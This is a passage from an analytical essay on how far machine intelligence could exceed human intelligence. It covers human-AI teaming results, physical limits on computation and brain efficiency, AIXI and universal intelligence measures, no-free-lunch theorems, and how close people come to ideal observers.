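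This advantage faded as engines improved. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) reports Kasparov's observation that the human partner moved from strategy to "quality control", checking that the engine's moves suited the broader plan. A stronger kind of engine, based on a neural network, became freely available in 2020. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of draws in classical chess, suggests that players preparing for games then stopped questioning the engine's choice and tried to understand it instead, though the study has no direct data on how players used their engines.

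Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared how the same people performed in three kinds of chess tournament. In conventional chess they played alone, in "centaur" chess they played with an engine, and in engine chess they selected and tuned engines that played by themselves. Chess skill stopped predicting success once engines were involved. Some people still did consistently better than others, thanks to an ability that was unrelated, or even negatively related, to chess skill. So the person still mattered, but this doesn't show that a centaur beats an engine, because people could also differ in how much they weaken the engine's play.

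Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, give formulas that keep these possibilities apart. If P(H) is a person's performance, P(A) the machine's and P(H+A) the performance of both together, then

augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

A strong engine greatly augments a beginner's play, but the synergy is negative if the beginner ever overrules the engine with a worse move, because the pair then plays worse than the engine would alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that a stronger engine gives a person fewer chances to improve its moves but still leaves chances to spoil them.

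A weaker partner can still help, but needs a good sense of when the machine is likely to be wrong. Suppose the person overrules the machine in a share *r* of decisions, and in those cases the person is right with frequency *h* and the machine would have been right with frequency *m*. The team then gains *r*(*h* − *m*) in accuracy over the machine alone. Take a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time and a person who is right 80 per cent of the time. If the person overrules the machine in a random tenth of cases, the team's accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points. If the person picks a tenth in which the machine is right only 60 per cent of the time, and is still right in 80 per cent of those cases, it rises by 2 points.

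People can also learn some of what chess engines discover. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero that were missing from human games, then taught them to four elite grandmasters. The grandmasters improved and could use what they had learned without the machine. This gives Deutsch some support, but the researchers had selected ideas that seemed teachable, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn.

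### People alone, AI alone, and both

Beyond chess, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents collect and analyse 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI scored on average 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of those without it. But only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. In those, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

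Vaccaro and her co-authors found the same pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone and 0.23 below the better of the two. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives a breakdown of the 2024 results that fits the formula for overruling. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 below the AI where the AI was better. People tended to discount the AI's advice even when it was right.

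These averages don't show what a well-run team could achieve. Results varied widely between experiments, and teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this link may not be causal. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because each experiment measures the person and the AI with some random error, and the higher of the two scores tends to be inflated by luck. This could explain a small shortfall, but hardly one of half a standard deviation. The automated analysis may also contain mistakes, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

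Better organization might recover some of the loss. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends deciding in advance whether the person or the machine has done better at each kind of task, when each should judge independently before they confer, and when to settle a disagreement by experiment. With such rules, a person would overrule the machine less often and for better reasons.

Testing Chollet's claim requires a different experiment, because in these studies the AI does some of the reasoning. A direct test would give people notebooks, databases, conventional software and plenty of time, and compare their performance with an AI system's on problems that are new to both.

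Even if adding people to machines lowers performance on average, people might still contribute something in better organized teams. To test this, experimenters would have to train skilled people in the best known way of dividing the work, let them leave any decision to the machine, and test each partner alone and both together on the same tasks. If the combination scored no higher than the machine alone, with a margin of error small enough to rule out a useful gain, and replacing the experts with novices made no difference, then the person would be contributing nothing to the solutions. People might still contribute by choosing which problems to solve. To test that, experimenters would have to let the machine choose its own problems and have independent judges compare them with the ones people chose.

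## How far physics allows a machine to exceed a brain

Some limits apply to every thinking machine, whatever its material. Genewein and colleagues, who expect machines to go well beyond people, name four from fundamental physics: the minimum energy for erasing information, the speed of light, the Bekenstein bound on how much information fits into a region of space, and Bremermann's limit on how fast matter can compute.

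| Limit | What it restricts | Value | Does it matter in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's minimum | Energy lost for each erased bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature | Not yet, but it would after a roughly millionfold gain in chip efficiency |
| Speed of light | How fast the parts of a machine exchange signals | 300,000 kilometres per second | Yes, it already affects how engineers lay out chips |
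| Bekenstein bound | Bits in a given space with a given energy | About 2.5 × 10⁴² for something with a brain's size and mass | No |
| Bremermann's limit | Operations per second for each kilogram | About 10⁵⁰ | No |

*Bremermann's limit in cGh-physics* (2009) traces the limit on how fast a given mass can process information to a 1962 paper by H. J. Bremermann. The usual calculation divides the total energy in a kilogram of matter, *mc*², by Planck's constant. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd notes that critics found a mistake in the reasoning, but he reaches a similar figure from a sounder result. A system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/(2*E*) seconds to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A one-kilogram computer could therefore perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

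Lloyd also explains why nobody should expect to build it. The computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Even if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun. Ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus might reach 10⁴⁰ operations per second, though Lloyd sees serious problems in getting data in and out.

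A brain also stores far less than the Bekenstein bound allows. A sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most 2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits. For a 1.4-kilogram brain, this limit is about 5 × 10²⁷ times the highest estimate of what its synapses could store.

### The price of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer (a different Landauer from the one who estimated human memory) found a limit that is much closer to real machines. It applies to operations that lose information. For example, an AND gate takes two bits and returns one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Someone who sees a 0 come out can't tell which of three possible inputs went in. The laws of motion never destroy information, so the missing information must have gone into the random movement of nearby molecules, which is heat. The minimum for each lost bit is

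*E* = *k*T ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the principle is little more than a rewriting of the definition of temperature, so new physics is unlikely to overturn it.

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at that minimum would be enough for 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. That is 70 million per second for each of its 10¹⁴ synapses, although the average synapse probably receives no more than one signal per second.

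To see how much of this energy the brain puts to use, we also need an estimate of how much it computes. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, asked how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), meaning additions, multiplications and the like, would let a computer match the brain at any mental task. His main method has three steps:

1. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second.
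2. So between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
3. Between 1 and 100 operations should capture the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. As a check, he took a program that uses about 10⁹ operations to classify a photograph, and scaled that figure up from the small part of the brain that does similar work to the whole brain. This gave between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, though he calls some of the inputs "very made-up".

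One FLOP erases more than one bit. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform about 10²¹ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s if it used today's multiplier designs. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, this computer could do between 10,000 and a million times as much computation as that. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the factor falls to between 100 and 10,000.

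Some estimates are much higher. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists figures that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave for simulating a brain, from 10¹⁸ FLOPS for a network of firing neurons to 10²⁵ if the simulation includes the cells' chemistry. The brain doesn't use enough energy to erase 10²⁵ bits per second, so that figure mostly reflects how much computation it takes to simulate chemistry digitally. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers estimated that running the brain's algorithms would take 10²¹, but *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* treats the question as open.

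*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) concludes that the brain's computing uses only 1.26 times Landauer's minimum. This assumes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at 64-bit precision and 128 bit erasures per operation. But the synapse measurements suggest a precision of four or five bits. With Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second and ten erasures per operation, the minimum would be 30 millionths of a watt, and the 3 watts the brain uses for computing and communication would be 100,000 times that.

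Today's chips are further from the minimum than the brain is, if Carlsmith's central estimate is right. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts the sustained efficiency of AI hardware in 2026 at about 10¹² FLOP per joule. A brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, or 50 times as much. But at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, 10¹³ FLOP/s, the brain would be half as efficient as the chips. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits on Landauer's scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

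### Why real devices pay more

A device that spent only *k*T ln 2 on holding each bit would be useless, because heat would keep flipping the bits. If an energy barrier *E* separates 0 from 1, the chance that heat carries a bit over it is roughly

P(error) = e^(−*E*/*k*T)

With an energy barrier of *k*T ln 2, which is Landauer's minimum, a bit has a one-half chance of error, so its value is random. A chip that switches 10¹⁹ times a second and can tolerate one error a year needs a barrier of about 61 *k*T, or 88 times that minimum. Ordinary chips lose this energy as heat at every switch.

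Moving bits usually takes more energy than switching them. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, count the energy used by both the transistors and the wires between them. Sending a bit means charging and discharging a wire, which takes *CV*² of energy, where *C* is the wire's capacitance and *V* the voltage. At one volt, sending a bit one millimetre along a typical chip wire takes about 10⁻¹³ joules, more than 30 million times the minimum energy needed to erase it.

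Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay, that these extra requirements put the brain close to the practical limit. He estimates that the brain has about a million kilometres of wiring carrying some ten bits per second, which needs about 1 watt to signal reliably at 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre. He thinks synapses multiply numbers by letting charged particles through. A count of *N* particles varies randomly by about √*N*, so telling 256 levels apart (8 bits) takes at least 256², or 65,536, particles. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000 and calculates that all the synapses together need between 0.1 and 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual use at about 10 watts, which would be within roughly a factor of ten of the best possible.

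*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that thermodynamics requires none of this energy use. A device can recover most of the energy in a bit's barrier when it erases the bit. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Multiplication doesn't require large numbers of particles, and the thermodynamic minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication is almost 20,000 times lower than Cannell's figure. Cannell answered that he meant computers people can build now, which dissipate the energy in their bits rather than recovering it, and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

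With that qualification, the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The brain could be within a factor of ten of the best noisy, heat-producing device that performs the same synaptic operations, and still use 10,000 times more energy than physics requires. Even the factor-of-ten claim is uncertain. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist, expects neurons to be very far from the theoretical limits because they use complicated machinery to send a single bit. Cannell's argument also takes the brain's operations as given. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* objected that this shows only that the brain is efficient at what it already does, and leaves open how much of that activity thinking requires.

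Another commenter compared birds with aircraft. Birds fly a long way on few calories, but an airliner flies faster because jet fuel is cheap. Electricity is cheap too. A machine that used a hundred times the brain's power would use about $2,000 of electricity a year at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 100-megawatt data centre at Sharma's 10¹² FLOP per joule performs 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. So even if Cannell is right about efficiency, that does little to limit how much computation a machine can do.

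### Limits that come from neurons

A brain can't use more power so easily. In 2011 Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* asked whether physics would stop the human brain from evolving into a more powerful one, and described four obstacles:

- **Energy.** The brain makes up 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses 20 per cent of the energy the body spends at rest. In newborns the share is 65 per cent.
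- **Speed.** Long nerve fibres have to be thicker to carry signals without extra delay. According to the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian, doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster.
- **Wiring.** In larger brains, a growing share of the volume goes to connections, and distant regions have relatively few direct links.
- **Noise.** Neurons fire by opening tiny protein valves called ion channels, which heat can open by accident. A thick fibre has enough channels to outvote a faulty one, but a thin fibre doesn't.

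If doubling a fibre's width makes its signals 40 per cent faster, then doubling their speed takes four times the width. In a brain twice as wide, each long fibre must be twice as long and carry signals twice as fast to keep the same delay. It then uses eight times the energy and, with 16 times the cross-section, takes up 32 times the space. The brain has only eight times the volume, so the fibres won't fit unless there are fewer of them or their signals take longer to arrive.

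Shrinking the parts would avoid this, but the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that fibres become "impossibly noisy" at 150 to 200 nanometres wide. The brain's thinnest fibres are already close to that width and probably produce about six false signals per second. Slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* likewise suggests that nerve fibres may be at or near their physical limit.

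Animals have evolved ways around some of these problems. In most mammals, species with larger brains have larger neurons, but in primates neuron size hardly changes with brain size. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a 45-kilogram brain. Laughlin doubts there is any hard limit on what a brain can do and expects diminishing returns instead.

These findings support the view that people are near the ceiling for their type of hardware, at least for brains of roughly human size, but they have little bearing on machines. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that such trade-offs belong to the biological material. A light pulse doesn't travel faster in a thicker optical fibre, and a transistor has no ion channels. Transistors in 2011 were already 22 nanometres across, far smaller than the thinnest workable nerve fibre. Engineers face a similar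 noise problem, since Scientific American expected a single misplaced boron atom to make a 10-nanometre transistor unpredictable. But engineers can change the material or the design, whereas evolution has to keep using neurons.

### How much faster a machine could think

According to Bostrom, neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, and their fastest signals travel at 120 metres per second. A 2-gigahertz chip completes ten million cycles between two such firings, and light travels 2.5 million times as fast as those signals.

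The speed of light also limits how large a fast mind can be. A nerve signal travelling at 120 metres per second crosses a 12-centimetre brain in a thousandth of a second. Light covers 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine that thought at human speed could be the size of a small country and still be as closely connected as a brain. To be that closely connected at 10,000 times human speed, a machine could be at most 30 metres across, about the length of a large computer room. At 2.5 million times human speed, it could be no larger than a brain.

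Yudkowsky and Soares estimate the factor of 10,000 in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by dividing ten million cycles by a thousand consecutive operations for each nerve signal. Those thousand operations cover only the passage of a signal, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this, and say they would be surprised if that computation needed many more than a thousand sequential steps. An extra thousand steps would still leave the machine 5,000 times faster than a person, but an extra 100,000 would leave it only about 100 times faster.

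A more serious weakness is that most chips have to fetch their data from separate memory, while the brain keeps its memory in the same synapses that do the computing. Cannell estimates that reading 10¹⁵ bits from memory chips 3 centimetres away takes about 3,000 joules. A machine that did this 100 times a second, roughly the brain's pace, would use 300 kilowatts. At 10,000 times that pace it would use 3 gigawatts, the output of about three nuclear reactors.

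Engineers can reduce the fetching needed per mind by using each value they fetch for many copies of the same mind. Cannell calculates that a thousand graphics chips, each with enough computing power for a brain but less than a thousandth of the memory, could together run a thousand copies at human speed. To make each copy think faster, engineers would probably have to put memory and computing in the same place, as the brain does. If such a machine used as much energy per operation as a brain, it would need 200 kilowatts to think 10,000 times as fast. A data centre could easily supply that much power, but the heat would be hard to remove from a space the size of a skull.

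Current language models have a much larger advantage over people in reading than in reasoning. Genewein and colleagues point out that they can take in several books in seconds. A model can process the words of a finished text in parallel, but it has to write, or reason in words, one step at a time.

Speed could also change which methods a mind can use. A commenter on Cannell's essay gave the example of calculating the sine of an angle. A computer limited to two steps would have to look up the answer in an enormous table, but with 200 steps it needs hardly any memory. People recognize a picture in well under a second, which leaves time for perhaps a hundred steps in a row. If a better method needed thousands, evolution could not have used it. Cannell answers that sequential methods lose much of their advantage once one counts the energy needed to move data. That is a good reason to expect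 large machines to work mostly in parallel, though they could still include a small, fast sequential processor.

### How much computation could still grow

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, tries to add up all the remaining room for AI progress, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Calculation | Main assumption |
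|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 | A gap of 5 between people and a projected AI model, plus 4 to 10 for improving on people | One machine operation is worth about one brain operation |
| Chips | About 6, of which 2 with present technology | From 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule | Devices can work close to Landauer's minimum |
| Production on Earth | About 5 | A 100 times larger share of electricity, from a supply 3,000 times larger | AI gets 10 to 30 per cent of a supply based on vast solar farms |
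| Production in space | About 9 more | A billion times more energy again | Machines capture all the Sun's light |

The total is 23 orders of magnitude without space and 32 with it. Forethought calls the work a "rough research note" and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. It also leaves out human constraints such as regulation, and warns that diminishing returns could slow progress long before any physical limit does.

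The software estimate is the largest and the least secure. Forethought assumes that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, which fits Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ per second if the brain runs at that rate for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. It compares that with 10²⁹ for GPT-6, a figure it projected from the growth between earlier models, and concludes that software could become at least 100,000 times more efficient. If the brain's true figure is 10¹⁷ per second, the gap shrinks to a factor of 1,000. The calculation also counts only what happens after birth. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so part of the gap may reflect a head start that a new machine doesn't have.

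The further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are a judgment about how much better than people a learner could be. Forethought mentions that people spend little of their lives on focused study, that much of the material they learn from is poor, that they have to coordinate through language, and that evolution searches blindly. These are reasonable grounds for expecting some improvement, but none of them shows how large it would be.

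The estimate for chips is better supported. Its 2 orders of magnitude for present technology come from Ho and colleagues, who modelled the energy of transistors and wires and found room for a 50- to 1,000-fold improvement over Nvidia's H100 chip, with a middle estimate of about 200. The other 4 orders of magnitude would need a different kind of device. Forethought assumes that a FLOP with 8-bit numbers has to erase only about ten bits, and that a machine can do this reliably with little more than the thermodynamic minimum energy. Physics allows this if the device recovers the energy in its bits (see the reply to Cannell), but nobody has built a competitive computer that does so.

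Reversible computing could go further. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation without erasing information along the way, so Landauer's minimum applies to erasure rather than computation. Correcting errors would still use energy, because the machine has to erase the faulty bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works on such machines, said that researchers still had to find out how little energy a reversible device can lose at a useful speed. He thought the switch to reversible computing might take decades even after they had solved the fundamental problems.

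### From computation to intelligence

Even with Forethought's 23 orders of magnitude more computing power, a machine that tries every combination of true-or-false choices could handle only 76 more choices. A better method might gain more than that on existing hardware. Genewein and colleagues likewise argue that, in search generally, extra computing power achieves little without good ways of deciding what to look at. They say it is hard to determine how computing power turns into ability.

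Thinking also requires more than a high number of operations per second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) warns that a computer could meet his estimate and still lack the memory, or the means of moving data, to do what a brain does. It would also need the right software, which he says may be very hard to create.

The physical case for a distant ceiling is strongest for the amount and speed of computation. A machine can use millions of times the brain's power, send signals millions of times faster, and perhaps use far less energy per operation. But more than half of Forethought's total on Earth comes from software, and no law of physics gives the efficiency of the best possible learning method.

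## How a maximum of intelligence can be defined, and how close people come

Computer scientists have described the best possible learner mathematically, although no computer could run it. The claim that people are near the ceiling is meaningless without such a standard. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the best-known standard in *Universal Intelligence*. They compared dozens of informal definitions of intelligence, settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula.

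In their framework, an agent acts, and an environment answers each action with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which someone tosses two coins and a player guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player notices and changes the guess. The score adds up an agent's success over every such environment:

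Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment. The sum runs over all environments that a computer program could simulate and that pay out a total reward of at most 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
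- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

The weights build in Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58, but computing it takes a longer program. The weights also penalize specialists. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that only kept statistics on which actions brought rewards would score higher.

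Hutter had already defined the agent with the highest possible score, called AIXI. It works like this:

1. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by simplicity.
2. After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule.
3. It calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action, averaged over the remaining hypotheses.
4. It takes the first step of the best one, then returns to step 2.

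Genewein and colleagues state that no other agent has a higher average reward than AIXI under these weights. Another agent can still do better in a particular environment. Suppose a man offers twenty $10 notes one at a time, and saying yes has always earned the note. Yes is then the intelligent answer in round 13. If he secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in that round, it is still the intelligent answer, but an agent that says no does better.

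This gives intelligence a maximum, but both AIXI and the score are incomputable because no program can find *K*(μ) for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore calls the score unsuitable for testing real agents directly. Legg and Hutter didn't know how people would score, but suggested that they might not score much higher than some learning programs, since so much of the brain specializes in handling the human senses.

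### The choice of programming language

The length of the shortest program, *K*, depends on the reference machine that runs it. Switching machines changes *K* by at most the length of a translating program, which hardly matters for complex objects. But it can greatly change the weights, because a 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly the choice of reference machine can distort an intelligence score. In one example, an environment has two buttons, and the first press brings either full reward forever or none. Some reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999. On that machine, every agent that first presses the rewarding button scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. A person would score near the maximum or the minimum depending on one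 press. More generally, any program, even one that does nothing, gets nearly the highest possible score on some reference machine. An AIXI built for one machine can also score close to the minimum on another.

Such machines are contrived, and Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple ones would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. But nobody has found a principled way to pick out the natural machines. So although the score has a maximum for each machine, how far people fall below it depends on which machine is chosen.

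### How fast an ideal learner learns

Prediction is a more favourable case, because a predictor doesn't have to choose which evidence to collect. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described the learner on which AIXI relies for its predictions. It considers every program that could be producing a sequence of bits, weights the programs by simplicity, and predicts the next bit from the weighted average. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives Solomonoff's limit on how wrong this learner can be. At each step, take the difference between the learner's probability for the next bit and the true probability, and square it. The expected total over an endless sequence is at most

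*K*(μ) × ln 2 ÷ 2

The proof has three main steps:

1. The learner gives the true environment a starting weight of about 2^(−*K*(μ)). The probability it gives to any sequence is therefore at least that fraction of the true one.
2. In logarithms, its total shortfall is at most *K*(μ) × ln 2.
3. At each step, the squared error is at most half the expected shortfall.

If 1,000 bits are enough to describe the environment, the limit is 1,000 × 0.693 ÷ 2, or about 347. A probability that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the learner can expect errors of that size or larger on at most 34,700 steps. After that, it predicts almost as well as someone who knew the environment's rules from the start. (A small constant, which depends on the reference machine, makes these figures approximate.)

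For a sequence with no randomness, the corresponding bound in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) is *K* × ln 2. If *K* is 1,000 bits, the learner will guess at most about 693 bits wrong, however long the sequence. No learner could do much better across all such sequences. If a sequence consists of 1,000 arbitrary bits followed by zeros, even a perfect reasoner will guess 500 of the arbitrary bits wrong on average. This supports Chollet's claim that learning efficiency has an upper bound.

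The bound ignores how much computing the learner needs. The learner would have to run every possible program, but some programs run forever, and no general method can determine which. Genewein and colleagues mention programs that approximate the ideal more closely as they get more computing power, but in the brute-force versions, each equal gain in intelligence takes far more computing than the last. Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing requirements out of their definition. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Leaving them out is reasonable for a definition, but it means that people could be far from Solomonoff's ideal and still close to the best that a computer with a brain's resources could do.

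### Whether minds form a single scale

In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly rejected the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale. He compared it with the old belief in a ladder of nature, and observed that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly saw a mind as a mixture of many abilities and wrote, "You cannot optimize every dimension." He also argued that intelligence must have a limit because nothing in physics is infinite, and asked, "Why can't we be at the maximum?"

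These points weaken each other. If intelligence has no single scale, there is no overall maximum for people to have reached. If each ability has its own scale, Kelly's own examples of squirrels and calculators show that people are well below the maximum on some of them. And a finite limit need not be close, as Yudkowsky told Chollet.

His point about trade-offs is better, but it holds only when resources are fixed. A phone takes worse pictures than a dedicated camera from the same year, but much better ones than a digital camera from 2000, and it also serves as a map and a calculator. Similarly, a machine with far more computing power than a brain might outperform it at everything.

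Kelly could also cite a theorem by Leike and Hutter. For any agent, some computable environment rewards exactly the choices that agent makes and punishes all others. So no agent can do better than another in some computable environments without doing worse in others. To rank minds, someone therefore has to decide which environments count, or how much each one counts.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which Towell and Chollet both used to argue against general intelligence, seem to show that no such decision can be fair. David Wolpert proved the first of them in the 1990s. They imply that no learner does better than guessing on average across all possible problems. Suppose someone knows which of ten mushrooms are poisonous and has to predict whether an eleventh is. For every possible world in which the eleventh is poisonous, there is another in which the first ten are the same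 but the eleventh is safe. If both worlds are equally likely, knowing about the ten doesn't help.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects that assuming all worlds are equally likely already implies that experience teaches nothing. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert says that the theorems are not a reason to adopt that assumption. He uses it as a tool for comparing methods.

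Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, checked whether real datasets look like a random sample of all possible datasets. If they did, almost none could be compressed, because the chance that a random string has a description even 100 bits shorter than itself is less than one in 10²⁹. But trained networks compressed the labels of most of the real datasets tested, often by a great deal. The researchers also rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into pictures and gave them to networks designed to recognize images. The networks still learned to predict the labels, so these very different problems must have some structure in common.

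A related theorem covers searching for the best option, such as the highest point on a map. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that if all the problems in a set are equally likely, every search method does equally well only when the set includes every reshuffling of each problem. Reshuffling the heights on a map would turn mountains into scattered spikes, and a climber could no longer find a summit by walking uphill. They conclude that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

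These findings support Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet that, in a world with patterns, some learners are more general than others. They don't determine exactly how much each task should count. Researchers can avoid that difficulty by choosing one task, calculating the best possible performance on it, and measuring how close people come to it.

### Seeing and touching

Psychologists call the best possible performer on such a task an ideal observer. In a typical vision experiment, they hide a pattern in random specks and measure how strong it must be for a person to recognize it. The person's efficiency is the signal energy an ideal observer would need divided by the energy the person needs. People reach about 50 per cent for some simple patterns. Bosco Tjan and colleagues found in 1995 that efficiency was below 10 per cent for three-dimensional objects. Denis Pelli and colleagues reported in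 2003 that efficiency is inversely proportional to the length of a word, so it is half as high for an eight-letter word as for a four-letter one. This is apparently because people have to recognize the letters separately, while an ideal observer uses the whole word at once.

People combine information from different senses much better. Suppose that someone judges the height of a ridge with a typical error of 3 millimetres by sight and 4 by touch. The best way to combine the two gives more weight to sight and has a typical error of

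√(3² × 4² ÷ (3² + 4²)) = 2.4 millimetres

In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested people on a task of this kind and found that they came close to the calculated optimum. When the ridge was harder to see, people relied more on touch, as the optimal strategy requires.

### Everyday predictions and probability

Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum applied the same approach to everyday judgment in 2006. They asked, for example, how much a film would earn in total if it had earned a certain amount so far, or how long a man of a given age would live. The best answer depends on how such quantities vary. If totals follow a power law, in which the frequency of a total T is proportional to T^(−γ), the best guess is

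2^(1/γ) × the amount so far

With a γ of 1.5, a film that has earned $40 million should earn about $63 million in total. Life spans cluster around an average, so the best guess for a man's life span is close to that average if he is young and a few years above his present age if he is very old. The typical answers followed both patterns and mostly came close to predictions calculated from real records. People overestimated the reigns of pharaohs, probably because few knew how long pharaohs ruled.

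Michael Mozer and colleagues objected in 2008 that a group's typical answer can be excellent even if each member remembers only two or three examples. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues then fed each person's answers back as new questions, and the results didn't fit this explanation. Individuals do seem to know a good deal about how such quantities vary. But they had years to learn it, so the experiments show how well people use their knowledge, not how efficiently they acquired it.

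Ward Edwards came closer to measuring learning efficiency in the 1960s. One bag contains 70 per cent red chips and 30 per cent blue, and another has the proportions reversed. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The odds that this is the mostly red bag are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁴, or about 30 to one, a probability of 97 per cent. Most people say between 70 and 80 per cent. Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should. That implies a learning efficiency of 20 to 50 per cent, although some people may just have been reluctant to state an extreme probability.

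In other problems, people infer too much from the evidence. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues told 60 students and staff at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives 5 per cent of healthy people a positive result. They then asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones will test positive along with the one who is ill, so the answer is about 2 per cent. The most common answer was 95 per cent, and 11 of the 60 got it right. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that stating such problems as counts of people instead of percentages raised the share of correct answers from 16 to 46 per cent. As with the imagined abacus, people did better with the same brain when the problem came in a form that suited it.

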